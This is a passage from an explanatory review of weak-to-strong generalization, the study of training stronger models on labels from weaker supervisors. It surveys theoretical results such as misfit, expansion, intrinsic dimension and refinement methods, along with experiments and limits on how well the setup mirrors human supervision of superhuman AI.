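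Convexity is also harder to achieve. A standard classifier uses an S-shaped curve to turn a weighted sum of features into a probability, and the average of two such curves is usually not a curve of the same kind. Mulgund and Pabbaraju addressed this by attaching k classifiers to the student and training a weighted average of their outputs. This adds a term to the bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, or √(c/k) when there are c possible answers.

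They tested this with k = 100 and GPT-2 as the teacher of three larger GPT-2 models on four language datasets, training only each model's classifier. Every student had a lower test loss than its teacher, and larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss. The researchers found the same pattern with AlexNet as the teacher of newer image models. On ImageNet, the larger of these students exceeded the 64.2% accuracy that OpenAI had reported for the same teacher and student.

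According to the theorem, the gain should be at least the misfit, give or take the extra term, but in these tests the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. The researchers attribute much of this gap to a failure of realizability, because even students trained on correct labels still had a sizeable test loss. When they replaced the correct answers with the predictions of the best such student, gain and misfit came much closer together, which is good evidence for their explanation. The result also confirms that the assumption fails on ordinary language and image tasks, so the inequality can't guarantee a student's improvement there.

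The guarantee is also about cross-entropy, not accuracy. A student can lower its cross-entropy by becoming less confident in its wrong answers, without getting any more questions right.

### Expansion

A different theory starts from the similarity between examples. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied teachers that label some examples, sometimes wrongly, and skip others. (Hunter Lang is not the Lang who tested the selective method for choosing labels.) An OpenAI grant for work on superhuman alignment paid for part of the project. The paper separates two effects:

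- **Pseudolabel correction.** The student is more accurate than its teacher on examples the teacher labelled.
- **Coverage expansion.** The student does well on examples the teacher skipped.

A student can correct some of its teacher's mistakes if it gives the same answer to neighbours, which are examples that ought to have the same answer, such as paraphrases of a sentence. Suppose a teacher mislabels one film review but correctly labels five paraphrases of it. If the student gives all six the same answer, it fits the teacher's labels best by choosing the correct one, because that contradicts only one label instead of five.

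Expansion is the condition that there are enough such neighbours. For two sets of examples A and B, and a constant c, it requires

share of A that neighbours U > c × share of B that lies in U

for every sufficiently large part U of B that matters to the student. It matters because of what follows when B is the set of correctly labelled examples and A the set of wrongly labelled ones. Say the teacher mislabels 10% of examples and c is 0.8. If the student is right on 98% of the correctly labelled examples, then the neighbours of those examples make up more than 78% of the wrongly labelled ones. A student that always treats neighbours alike gets these right as well. Its total error is below 4%, compared with 10% for its teacher.

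The theorem has to work from what an experimenter can observe, which is how often the student disagrees with the weak labels. For a student that always treats neighbours alike, it becomes

student error ≤ disagreement + α(1 − 1.5c)

where α is the teacher's error rate. In the example the student disagrees with about 10% of the labels, so the bound is 0.10 + 0.10 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.08. This is looser than 4% but still better than the teacher. Without expansion, the best available bound would be the disagreement plus the teacher's error, or 20%. Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that give most examples the same answer as most of their neighbours, which is more realistic than perfect consistency.

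For examples the teacher skipped, the proof requires enough neighbours among both the examples it labelled correctly and those it labelled wrongly. If this holds, a student that fits the teacher's labels fairly well and gives neighbours the same label can't be wrong on many of the skipped examples, even though it never saw them in training.

Disagreement with the teacher lowers the bound on the student's error in Charikar and colleagues' misfit theorem but raises the expansion bound. The two theories are still compatible. In both, the student is trained to fit the weak labels as closely as possible, and something about the student stops it from fitting the teacher's mistakes. The bounds differ because the disagreement in the misfit theorem is what remains after the best possible fit, whereas the expansion bound also covers students that disagree for no good reason. Neither theory implies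 that a student improves just by disagreeing more.

### Checking for expansion in film reviews

Unlike most earlier work with similar assumptions, the paper tries to check whether expansion occurs in real data. The task was to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. The teacher was a crude rule that labelled each review by whether "incredible" or "horrible" appeared more often, and skipped reviews where the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers.

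The choice of student matters because a classifier that counts words could learn the two-word rule perfectly, and would then be no better than the rule. SentenceBERT represents overall meaning, so a classifier built on it can't isolate the two words as easily.

To find neighbours, Lang and colleagues used a paraphrasing model that they prevented from writing either word. To connect a wrongly labelled review with a correctly labelled neighbour, they had GPT-4 rewrite a sentence so that it included the right word. Finding the exact value of c would have meant searching for the worst case among all the students that training could produce, which is impractical. They trained students on many different samples and took the lowest value they found. The results for reviews that the teacher labelled were:

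| True class | Measured c | Teacher's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The theory distinguished the class in which the student corrected its teacher from the class in which it didn't. On reviews that the teacher had skipped, the student misclassified 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, within the respective bounds of 37% and 33%. These error rates are the worst of five runs, and the bounds come from a tighter version of the theorem.

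In the literature on misfit and expansion, this is the most direct check of a theory's central assumption, but it covers only two classes in one dataset. The search may also have missed the worst case, which would make the true c lower than estimated and the bounds too optimistic. The teacher was a word-counting rule, which behaves quite differently from a small language model, whose mistakes are unlikely to depend on two words.

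### Noise and intrinsic dimension

Misfit and expansion both attribute the gain to teacher mistakes that the student can't easily fit, but they explain less about why a teacher capable of the task makes mistakes at all. *Discrepancies are Virtue* starts from OpenAI's observation that students also outperformed their teachers on easier tasks, where the teacher had enough capacity to do well. It argues that a capable teacher still makes errors because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels, and that the student can average much of that noise away.

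The theory treats finetuning as linear regression on features that the model already has. Most of a large model's features are irrelevant to any one task, and the number that matter is called the intrinsic dimension. Four numbers determine the result, along with the overlap between the two models:

- d_w and d_s are the intrinsic dimensions of the teacher and the student.
- n is the number of correct but noisy labels used to train the teacher.
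- N is the number of weak labels used to train the student.
- The overlap is roughly the number of relevant features that the two models share. It lies between zero and the smaller of d_w and d_s.

The teacher's error from noise is proportional to d_w / n. The student's is proportional to

overlap / n + (d_s / N) × (d_w − overlap) / n

The student inherits all of the noise in the features it shares with its teacher, but reduces the noise in the teacher's other features to d_s / N of its original level. If d_w = 200, d_s = 100, n = 1,000, N = 10,000 and the overlap is 40, the teacher's noise is 0.2. The student's is 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.16, or about 0.042, which is nearly four fifths lower. With an overlap of 100, the largest possible here, the student's noise would be about 0.1. Adding weak labels reduces only the noise from the unshared features, so the student's noise cannot fall below the amount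 it inherits from the shared ones.

The paper illustrates this with the task of recognising a car's make. The teacher uses the complicated shape of the whole car, while the student uses the logo. The mistakes the teacher makes because it has seen too few shapes are almost unrelated to logos, so from the student's point of view they are random and cancel out over many examples.

A student can therefore gain in two ways, by needing fewer features than its teacher or by using different ones. The theory in *Discrepancies are Virtue* draws on a 2021 finding by Aghajanyan and colleagues that better pretrained models tend to have a lower intrinsic dimension on language tasks. It also explains the complementary knowledge described in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, which found that students gained more from teachers less similar to themselves. This match is encouraging,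 but the two papers appeared at about the same time, so it wasn't a test of an earlier prediction. *Discrepancies are Virtue* reports supporting experiments on simulated data and on real image and language tasks.

The formula assumes that both models can represent the task so well that their remaining errors are small compared with the noise in the labels. This fits a capable teacher with too little clean data, but not a teacher that consistently misunderstands hard questions, because averaging over more examples doesn't remove a consistent mistake. The exact result also requires the features to follow a Gaussian distribution.

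### What pretraining contributes

The theories above assume that the student starts with good features, without explaining where they came from. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao and colleagues model pretraining itself. In their simplified task, the correct answer depends only on how far an example lies along a single hidden direction in d-dimensional space. The function that gives the answer is nonlinear, with no simple upward or U-shaped trend for training to follow. The student has to find the direction, and the teacher already has a rough estimate of it.

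A student that starts from a random direction is almost certain to fail. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a correlation of only about 0.01 with the correct one, so the two are more than 89 degrees apart. Building on a result by Jones-McCormick and colleagues, Yao and colleagues show that if the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, such a student makes essentially no progress in very high dimensions, even when it trains on correct labels.

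In their model, pretraining gives the student a better start. The unlabelled data vary more along one particular direction, pretraining picks it out, and it lies close to the hidden direction. Once the student is near enough, the average training signal from the weak labels satisfies

pull towards the correct direction ≥ μ × distance² − φ × distance

μ reflects how steeply the error rises away from the correct answer, and φ is a limit on how far the teacher's mistakes distort the signal. The right-hand side is positive as long as the distance is greater than φ/μ. The student therefore keeps improving until it is about that far from the correct direction, and further progress is no longer guaranteed. A teacher with a smaller bias leaves it closer to the truth. Whether the student ends up ahead of its teacher depends on whether it stalls before or after passing it.

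The proof's "near enough" condition is strict. For three example functions, the guaranteed region extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the correct direction. In simulations, the student succeeded from as far away as about 50 degrees, so the guarantee is very conservative.

The effect appears abruptly in saved versions of Pythia and OLMo, which fits this account. Yao and colleagues also found that a model's ability to outperform a weaker teacher correlated with how clearly it represented concepts as directions in its internal activations. But a barely pretrained model is bad at most tasks regardless of how it is trained, and in the theory a randomly initialized student fails even with correct labels. The results therefore show that pretraining matters for learning hard tasks from limited data, but not that learning from weak labels in particular requires it.

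Yao and colleagues limit their claim to language models and accept that students without pretraining can sometimes outperform their teachers. The image classifiers that Guo and colleagues apparently trained from random weights on CIFAR-100 may be an example.

### How weak labels might elicit a feature

The second paper from May 2026, *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026), studies what finetuning does to knowledge the student already has. It represents a reward model as a network with one layer of neurons between input and output. The true reward is a sum of parts, one for each of several tasks, and each part depends on its own hidden direction. For each direction, the student has learned from pretraining a smaller space that contains it, with s dimensions out of d, but not the direction itself. The teacher is a small network that has nearly learned the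 direction for one task.

They prove that the student can find this direction from a number of examples that grows roughly as s^1.5, however large d is. Under their assumptions, the teacher, which had to learn from correct labels, needs a number of examples that grows roughly as d² × s or faster. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, the student needs about a thousand examples and the teacher about ten billion, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. These numbers aren't realistic for any actual model, but the result makes the idea of elicitation precise, because the labels only have to pick out one direction in a small space that the student already knows.

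However, the theorem does not by itself explain why students outperform their teachers, because the accuracy it guarantees for the student's direction is never better than the teacher's own. Awano and Suzuki get weak-to-strong generalization by combining this theorem with a second result, that the student keeps what it knew about the other tasks. In their model the student is better overall because it adds the teacher's speciality to its existing knowledge, whereas in OpenAI's experiment the student was better at the task the teacher had labelled.

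Awano and Suzuki also prove that ordinary finetuning makes the student forget tasks whose directions resemble the new task's, whereas their weak-to-strong method preserves those tasks if they have enough neurons. This benefit may come from the choice of training examples rather than from the weak labels, because the two methods use different examples. The weak-to-strong student produces its own, nearly all from the relevant small space, and the algorithm transforms the teacher's scores before using them. Ordinary finetuning uses examples from the whole space, with correct scores. OpenAI's students didn't produce their own examples, and some lost ability in chess. Awano and Suzuki tested their results only on artificial data.

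### Which of OpenAI's observations do the theories explain?

| Theory | OpenAI's observation that it fits | What it adds | Evidence for the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit | Students that copied their teacher less tended to improve more | The gain is at least as large as the misfit | Close match in simulations, but the misfit was too large in real classification tasks |
| Expansion | Students coped better with random mistakes than with patterned ones | Students correct mistakes only where there are enough correctly labelled neighbours | Two classes of film review |
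| Intrinsic dimension | Students also improved on easier tasks | Teachers that use different features produce better students | The paper's own experiments and a separate study from the same period |
| Pretraining | Accuracy rose early in training | The effect requires a good enough starting point | Saved versions of Pythia and OLMo |
| Feature elicitation | Finetuning on weak labels made correct answers easier to read from the model's activations | Weak-to-strong training can preserve other abilities | Artificial data |

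Lang and colleagues don't discuss OpenAI's artificial teachers, so the second row needs some explanation. If wrong labels fall on random examples, most of a wrongly labelled example's neighbours have correct labels. If they fall on the longest examples, the neighbours are probably long too and have the same wrong labels, so the student has nothing to correct them with. The misfit theorem leads to a similar conclusion, because a student can easily represent a rule about length but not scattered mistakes. However, Charikar and colleagues point out that all kinds of disagreement help equally under their theorem's assumptions. They expect the kind to matter in classification.

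The 2026 theory of pretraining explains why OpenAI's large students improved early in training, but it predicts that their accuracy would level off rather than fall. Medvedev and colleagues, whom Awano and Suzuki cite, give a separate mathematical explanation of why stopping training early helps.

The theories are weakest at explaining differences between tasks, such as the poor results on reward modelling and the opposite effects of student size on language tasks and in chess. Reward modelling may give poor results because base models don't represent human preferences well enough for the misfit theorem to apply, which agrees with OpenAI's suspicion. But this is an explanation after the fact, and a prediction would have required measuring the student's representation before training and calculating the gain.

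The case for training with reverse KL comes closest to being a new prediction that others later confirmed. In early 2025, Yao, Yang and colleagues, and then Mulgund and Pabbaraju, gave theoretical reasons to use it. Lang, Huang and Li later tested it on a much larger student, and their results favoured it over naive finetuning. This is only partial confirmation, because the theorems guarantee an improvement over the teacher under reverse KL but don't establish that the ordinary loss would do worse.

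## When does theory say weak supervision will fail?

Weak supervision stops helping when the student can learn the teacher's mistakes as easily as the correct answers. Proofs published since 2024 show this for teachers with a consistent bias, teachers that label unfamiliar kinds of data, and students that train too long. Some of these proofs also use a higher standard than OpenAI did, under which the student must reach the truth and not just beat its teacher.

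Suppose the correct answer to every question is twice the number in the question. One teacher makes random errors, so for the number 10 it might answer 17 one time and 23 the next, but its answers average 20. Another teacher always answers 10% too high, so it answers 22. A student fits the best straight-line rule to a very large number of labels from one of these teachers. It learns to multiply by 2 if the labels come from the first teacher, because the errors cancel. It learns to multiply by 2.2 if they come from the second, and more labels won't correct this.

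A systematic error can still shrink if the student has no way to represent it. For example, suppose the task is to double a number, and the teacher's answers are 10% too high on half of the questions. If the student can't tell the two halves apart, it learns to multiply by 2.1, and its average squared error is half the teacher's.

### Naive finetuning with a biased teacher

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as transfer learning, which means applying what a model learned from one dataset to a related one. In this framework, the strong model can already answer in several ways, called concepts, such as in the voice of an ordinary assistant or a pirate. Aligning the model means getting it to use one particular concept. The teacher already uses that concept, but its answers are less accurate.

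For example, Falcon-7B, a small open model, was told to answer as a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it answered in pirate style but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The student should learn the style and ignore the mistake.

In the mathematical version, each concept is a linear function of the question, and the functions are perpendicular to one another. A noisy teacher uses the correct function but adds random errors. A biased teacher uses a slightly wrong function. Naive finetuning fits the weak labels while staying fairly close to the untrained strong model, and a number η sets how strongly the untrained model holds the student back. With a biased teacher,

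student error ≥ (1/(1+η))² × teacher's squared bias + (η/(1+η))² × untrained model's squared bias + η/(1+η)² × (1 − a)(1 − c)

Here a is the weight that the untrained model gives to the right concept, and c measures how closely the teacher's function matches the correct one.

The student inherits all of the teacher's bias at η = 0 and keeps the untrained model's bias when η is very large. Suppose the teacher's squared bias is 0.4, the untrained model's is 0.5, a is 0.5, c is 0.8 and η is 1. The bound is then 0.1 + 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.25. This is lower than the teacher's 0.4, so the result doesn't rule out the student beating its teacher. But averaging two biased models doesn't produce an unbiased one, even with more weak labels.

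With a noisy teacher and η = 0, the student has no bias. It only needs more examples than it would with correct labels.

### Rewriting the weak labels

Somerstep and colleagues propose a method they call refinement, in which the strong model rewrites the labels before training on them. They first prompt the strong model with several weakly labelled examples and have it answer each of the other training questions. They then finetune it on those answers. When they gave GPT-3.5 pirate-style examples, it answered the film question in the same style but correctly named Paul Newman. Yang and colleagues developed a similar method for mathematics around the same time.

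Apart from constant factors, the student's error after refinement is at most

(d × σ²) / refined labels + (odds against the right concept) × e^(−ρ × examples in the prompt)

where d is the number of dimensions of the question, σ² is the noise in the strong model's own answers, and ρ gets smaller as the teacher gets worse. If the odds against the right concept are 10 to 1 and ρ is 0.5, the second term is about 0.07 with ten examples in the prompt and 0.0005 with twenty. A worse teacher therefore has to supply more examples, but its bias doesn't limit the student permanently. The proof assumes that the strong model treats the examples as independent and already has the right concept, so refinement can't teach it anything new.

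In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o-mini to talk like a pirate and tested it on 100 questions about common misconceptions. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10, first for content and then for style:

| Teacher | Refined labels | Bootstrapping | Doubled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 7.3 / 8.0 | 3.8 / 8.4 | 7.9 / 2.4 |
| Gemma-2B | 7.1 / 7.7 | 5.3 / 8.5 | 6.5 / 5.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.1 / 7.9 | 3.1 / 7.9 | 7.2 / 3.6 |
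| Falcon-7B | 7.6 / 5.7 | 2.9 / 4.5 | 6.1 / 3.6 |

Bootstrapping, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the intermediate model, usually transferred the style but damaged the content. The last column shows a substitute for OpenAI's confidence loss, which the researchers couldn't use because they had no access to the model's weights. Instead, they gave the student two answers to each question, one from the teacher and one from the strong model. This mostly preserved the content but transferred little of the style. The substitute isn't a fair test of the confidence loss, which gives the student's own predictions more weight as training proceeds.

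This task suits the theory because style and accuracy are easy to separate. Mathematics is a harder test because the teacher has to help with the content itself. Naive finetuning of GPT-3.5-Turbo failed on both GSM8K and MATH with all three teachers and often made the model much worse, while finetuning on refined labels improved it. For GPT-4o-mini, refinement did better than naive finetuning, but the gains over the model without finetuning were small.

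Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has happened only if the student performs better than the strong model does without weak supervision. OpenAI did compare students with models it hadn't finetuned, on seven language tasks and in chess, so Somerstep and colleagues are not quite right to say that it didn't make this comparison. However, PGR doesn't take this comparison into account.

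### Why refinement also falls short

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) asked whether any method could beat refinement. They generalized the same framework and set two conditions for success. The student must converge on the correct function given unlimited data, and the task must be hard enough that neither the weak labels nor the strong model's own outputs would suffice alone.

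Naive finetuning fails the first condition because both sources are biased. Refinement fails because the strong model has to infer the concept from imperfect examples. Suppose the model should always answer as a pirate, but after reading the prompt it still assigns a 5% probability to the ordinary assistant's voice. About 5% of the refined labels will then be in the wrong voice, no matter how many questions the researchers refine.

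This need not conflict with the earlier theorem, in which the error from wrong concepts shrinks exponentially as examples are added to the prompt. Here, the prompt stays the same length while the amount of training data grows. For a single concept that is easy to recognise, a longer prompt could make the remaining error negligible.

In another version of refinement, the strong model corrects one weak answer at a time. This works when the answer clearly doesn't fit any of the wrong concepts. But if the teacher's mistake is large, the answer may seem to come from a wrong concept, and the correction will be wrong too.

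The researchers did find a procedure that converges on the correct function:

1. Fit a statistical model that separates the strong model's outputs into concepts.
2. Do the same for the weak labels, to estimate how often the teacher uses each concept.
3. Match each of the teacher's concepts to the most similar one in the strong model.
4. Combine the teacher's proportions with the strong model's version of each concept.

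The procedure takes the choice of concept from the teacher and the content from the strong model, so the teacher's factual errors are not carried over. But the experimenter must know the mathematical form of the concepts and recover them from outputs alone. In the version meant to resemble a language model, every hidden state must be able to produce at least one word that no other state can. Each of the teacher's concepts must also be closer to its counterpart in the strong model than to any other, by a clear margin. For one kind of regression, the upper bound on the error shrinks only in proportion to the eighth root of the number of examples, so halving it requires 256 times as many.

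Somerstep and colleagues call the procedure idealized and doubt it would work for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. They tested it with two personas as the concepts. They sorted the strong model's answers into clusters, picked the cluster closest to the weak answers, and finetuned GPT-4o-mini on it. The model learned the persona without losing accuracy. Separating two obvious personas is much easier than separating correct and incorrect ways of reasoning, so this test doesn't show that the procedure is practical.

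### Limits on accuracy and calibration

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived bounds that don't depend on concepts or on the kind of mistake the teacher makes. For classification, they proved that

teacher's error − C√disagreement ≤ student's error ≤ teacher's error + C√disagreement

The errors and the disagreement are KL divergences, and C is a constant. A student can therefore be much better than its teacher only if it disagrees with the teacher substantially. Naive training reduces that disagreement, and therefore the largest possible gain. The bounds also allow the student to be worse than its teacher by the same amount, so they don't guarantee improvement. For regression, the same paper proves a gain at least as large as the misfit, but only under the strong assumptions of the misfit theorem. Training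 with forward KL instead of reverse KL requires one more assumption.

The researchers proved a similar result for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 70% sure of its answers, about 70% of them are right. The student's calibration error differs from the teacher's by at most

2√(1 − e^(−disagreement))

on a scale from 0 to 2. A student that closely imitates a badly calibrated teacher will therefore be badly calibrated too. The bound is loose, however. Pythia-70M, one of the teachers in the experiments, had a calibration error of about 0.10 on this scale. Even if a student's disagreement with it were only 0.01, the student's calibration error could be anywhere from 0 to 0.30.

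In tests on harmlessness preferences, GPT-2 and Pythia students copied their teachers more closely and became less accurate as they trained for more epochs. Their calibration improved, because the small teachers happened to be well calibrated. The advice to avoid long training therefore applies to accuracy, but whether it applies to calibration depends on the teacher.

GPT-2-XL fell below the 90.95% accuracy of its teacher, the smallest GPT-2. The researchers attribute this to overfitting. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because a perfect imitation would match the teacher's accuracy. Repeated passes through only 4,000 weakly labelled examples may have caused some ordinary overfitting as well.

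### Spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a pattern that usually accompanies the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. For example, most photographs of cows show pastures, so a model may learn to rely on the grass. It would then do badly on a minority group such as cows photographed in a desert.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied what happens when the minority group makes up a share ℓ of the teacher's training data, u of the student's and t of the test data. Their theory uses linear regression, with models that can both represent the correct answer. The teacher's errors come from noise in its limited set of correct labels. If the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and weak labels are plentiful, the student's gain is proportional to

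(p − 1) + S × [(t − ℓ)² − (u − ℓ)²]

where p − 1 is the number of group-related features the teacher uses and S is how far apart the groups are, relative to the variation within them. The first part is the benefit from averaging away noise, and the second is the effect of the spurious correlation.

If minority examples make up 40% of the teacher's data, 10% of the student's data and 50% of the test data, the bracket is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08. The student then does worse than its teacher whenever S is more than 12.5 times p − 1, however many weak labels it gets. If minority examples also make up 40% of the student's data, the bracket is 0.01 and the student does better than its teacher.

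The reason is similar to why a fitted line is most reliable near the average of the data used to fit it. The student learns the teacher's average behaviour on the examples the teacher labels. If those examples have a different mix of groups from the teacher's training data, the teacher's labels are less reliable and the student learns the extra error.

It follows that training the student on balanced data can reduce its gain if the teacher learned from unbalanced data. Experiments on four image datasets confirmed this. When the teacher was trained on the original data, in which the minority group made up at most 5% of examples, the student's gain shrank as the minority share of the student's data rose towards 50%. The gain grew with the minority share when the teacher had learned from balanced data.

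Their remedy is to retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, using a loss that penalizes strong disagreement with a weak label less than cross-entropy does. The method doesn't require group labels. It improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and type of mismatch. The mean relative improvement over naive finetuning ranged from 4.3% to 11.7% across the four datasets. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy improved by 21.1% on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds and their backgrounds, and by 3.8% and 7.7% on the two other datasets that had groups.

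When the teacher had learned from unbalanced data, choosing confident examples mattered much more than the new loss. Training on all the examples reduced average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, whereas replacing the new loss with ordinary cross-entropy reduced it by no more than 1 point. The selection also tended to discard minority examples, which made the student's data more like the teacher's. This fits the theory, but it means the method works partly by learning from fewer minority examples.

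### Unfamiliar data

A teacher can also fail because it has never seen the kind of data it has to label. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained teachers on ordinary ImageNet pictures and had them label corrupted ones. Students trained on these labels did worse than their teachers on 11 of 19 types of corruption. This result is experimental, but the theories would predict it if corruption makes the teacher's mistakes more systematic.

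Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak models. The student first trains only on examples on which they all agree. It then learns how much weight to give each weak model while it continues to learn the task. The researchers tested it on wildlife photographs from new camera locations (iWildCam), tissue images from new hospitals (Camelyon17) and satellite images from a different period (FMoW). The table shows accuracy in percent, with three weak models for the ensemble and RAVEN:

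| Dataset | Teacher | Naive student | Equal-weight ensemble | RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 43.8 | 46.8 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Camelyon17 | 66.9 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| FMoW | 26.2 | 25.7 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 59.7 |

Average PGR was 1.8% for naive finetuning, 10.4% for the equal-weight ensemble and 16.1% for RAVEN. Jeon and colleagues describe RAVEN's gain as a 55% improvement, which is relative to the ensemble's score. The absolute gain is less than 6 percentage points, and most of the gap to the ceiling remains. Naive finetuning recovered about 61% of the gap on ordinary ImageNet pictures, where teacher and student saw similar data.

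RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate weak model, although it had no correct labels to show which model that was. The weak models differed only in their random starting points, and the researchers question whether this represents the variety among human annotators. Training the student first on examples where all the weak models agree is also risky, because if the models share a mistake, the student learns it first.

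A student can still gain from weak supervision when the data are unfamiliar to its teacher. When a teacher trained on helpfulness preferences supervised a student on harmlessness, naive finetuning recovered 21.8% of the gap, compared with 23.3% when the teacher had also learned from harmlessness data. The student had three times as many examples in the first case, which may have hidden some of the harm from the unfamiliar data.

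### Why other proofs still find a gain

The misfit theorem guarantees a gain only as large as the part of the teacher's answers that the student can't fit. In the transfer-learning framework of Somerstep and colleagues, the student can learn any linear function, including the teacher's wrong one. With η = 0 and plenty of data, it fits a biased teacher perfectly, so the misfit is zero and the theorem, like the framework, predicts no gain. The expansion theory doesn't guarantee a gain either if the teacher makes the same mistake on every similar example, because it relies on correctly labelled neighbours.

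Liu and colleagues' formula also extends a proof that a student can outperform its teacher. Without spurious correlations, the formula reduces to the result in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, where the student averages away noise from features it doesn't share with its teacher.

Whether the student beats its teacher can depend on the number of weak labels, even when the teacher's errors are random. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear regression in which teacher and student are the same kind of model and training always runs to completion. The student does better than the teacher only if the number of labels lies within a certain range. With too few, it lacks enough information about the task, and with too many, it reproduces the teacher's noise. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, more labels keep helping because the student's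 features differ from the teacher's, so it can't copy all of the noise.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* describes another case, in which there is little data relative to the noise in the examples. The student then overfits its training labels, and whether it still generalizes depends on the amount of data.

Finally, a student can improve greatly on its teacher and still make errors. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analysed simple two-layer networks where the strong model is wider than the weak one. In the most favourable case, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constants, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of 0.01. This matches a general lower bound proved by Medvedev and colleagues, so in this kind of network the student can't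 do better than squaring the teacher's error, and its error reaches zero only if the teacher's does.

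## How closely does the setup resemble people supervising superhuman AI?

The experiment closely resembles the future problem in one way, because the supervisor knows less than the model it supervises. It differs in several other ways, most of which probably make the results look too good. The most serious difference is that experimenters can check every result against correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman model wouldn't have.

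How much this matters depends on how far ahead of people the model is. OpenAI planned to align the first model capable of doing alignment research and have it help align better ones. Burns and colleagues assumed that this model would be only moderately superhuman, so weak supervision might have to bridge a gap of, say, four orders of magnitude in effective compute. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization*, consider a harder problem, in which AI far surpasses people in every field. Their example is a mediocre mathematician overseeing an AI that claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. The mathematician can neither supply a correct proof nor foresee the risks. Kim, Yi and colleagues still think aligning such an AI is possible, assuming that training can close moderate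 gaps without correct answers. Experiments with small models are better evidence about moderate gaps than about one as large as the mathematician's.

### Copying human mistakes

A future model trained on a lot of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. If people then train it on flawed ratings, it may just learn to predict the ratings, mistakes included. OpenAI's students had no comparable training in predicting small models, a difference that Burns and colleagues call imitation saliency, and the larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. The good results may therefore depend on the supervisors being hard to imitate, whereas a superhuman model wouldn't have that difficulty with people. When OpenAI made copying trivial by putting the supervisor's answer into every question, almost all of the improvement disappeared.

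The researchers also built pairs of models in which the student could copy its supervisor exactly. They ran the SciQ science questions through a medium-sized model and recorded its internal activations, which gave them a long list of numbers for each question. The supervisor was a linear classifier that used only the first part of the list. The student was the same kind of classifier but used the whole list, so it could reproduce the supervisor by ignoring the extra numbers. They compared three kinds of label:

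- With the supervisor's own labels, the student improved very little and copied many of the supervisor's errors.
- With correct labels flipped at random to the same accuracy, the student did much better than its labels.
- With the supervisor's labels plus random noise, the student came close to the supervisor's original accuracy. It removed the noise but kept the supervisor's own mistakes.

This supports the objection and is consistent with the proofs about systematic error. But a model that can predict people's mistakes won't necessarily adopt them. It may represent both what is true and what people tend to say, and whether it adopts the mistakes depends on which of the two the training brings out.

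Copying the supervisor isn't always a failure. A supervisor can be wrong about a science question, but when people rate answers by preference, their ratings partly define what the model ought to do. Few people would want a superhuman model to replace their preferences with different ones. The analogy works best when people know what outcome they want but can't tell which behaviour would achieve it. In an extreme case, their ratings would be little better than guesses, and they would probably do better to describe the goal in words.

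### Human supervisors

Small models may also make different mistakes from people. Burns and colleagues proposed having third-grade children supervise the strongest models of the time, to see whether the results resemble those from small-model supervisors, but did not run the experiment. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* queries the supervisor several times and gives less weight to uncertain labels. The method is meant to work with human labels too, but the paper leaves differences in annotators' biases and expertise to further research. These differences could matter a lot, because a person with a firm misconception will give the same wrong answer every time and so look reliable.

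Experiments that use a small model in place of a person can also underestimate how well people would supervise. Carro and colleagues found that people corrected their judgments through debate while weaker AI models did not.

### Knowledge the student has already read

OpenAI's student models had probably already seen much of what the experiment was supposed to elicit. Simple science questions like those in SciQ, for example, are very likely to appear in some form in GPT-4's pretraining data. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage. A superhuman model may have learned its most important abilities in other ways, such as reinforcement learning, without reading examples of people using them. Burns and colleagues expect such abilities to be harder to elicit.

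OpenAI's 2023 paper partly answers this objection with an experiment in which AlexNet supervised two DINO vision models, which had been pretrained without classification labels. The researchers left the DINO models unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top of each, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 ImageNet pictures. Both students outperformed AlexNet. Weak labels can therefore elicit a distinction even if the student's pretraining included no labeled examples of it.

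People can do this task easily, so the experiment doesn't show that weak labels can elicit superhuman knowledge. A linear classifier on fixed features also has limited capacity to copy AlexNet's mistakes. So the experiment removes one difference from the real problem but may widen the difference in how easily the student can copy its supervisor's mistakes.

Leakage may also explain why prompting OpenAI's largest models worked so well, even with weakly labelled examples. Finetuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than prompting.

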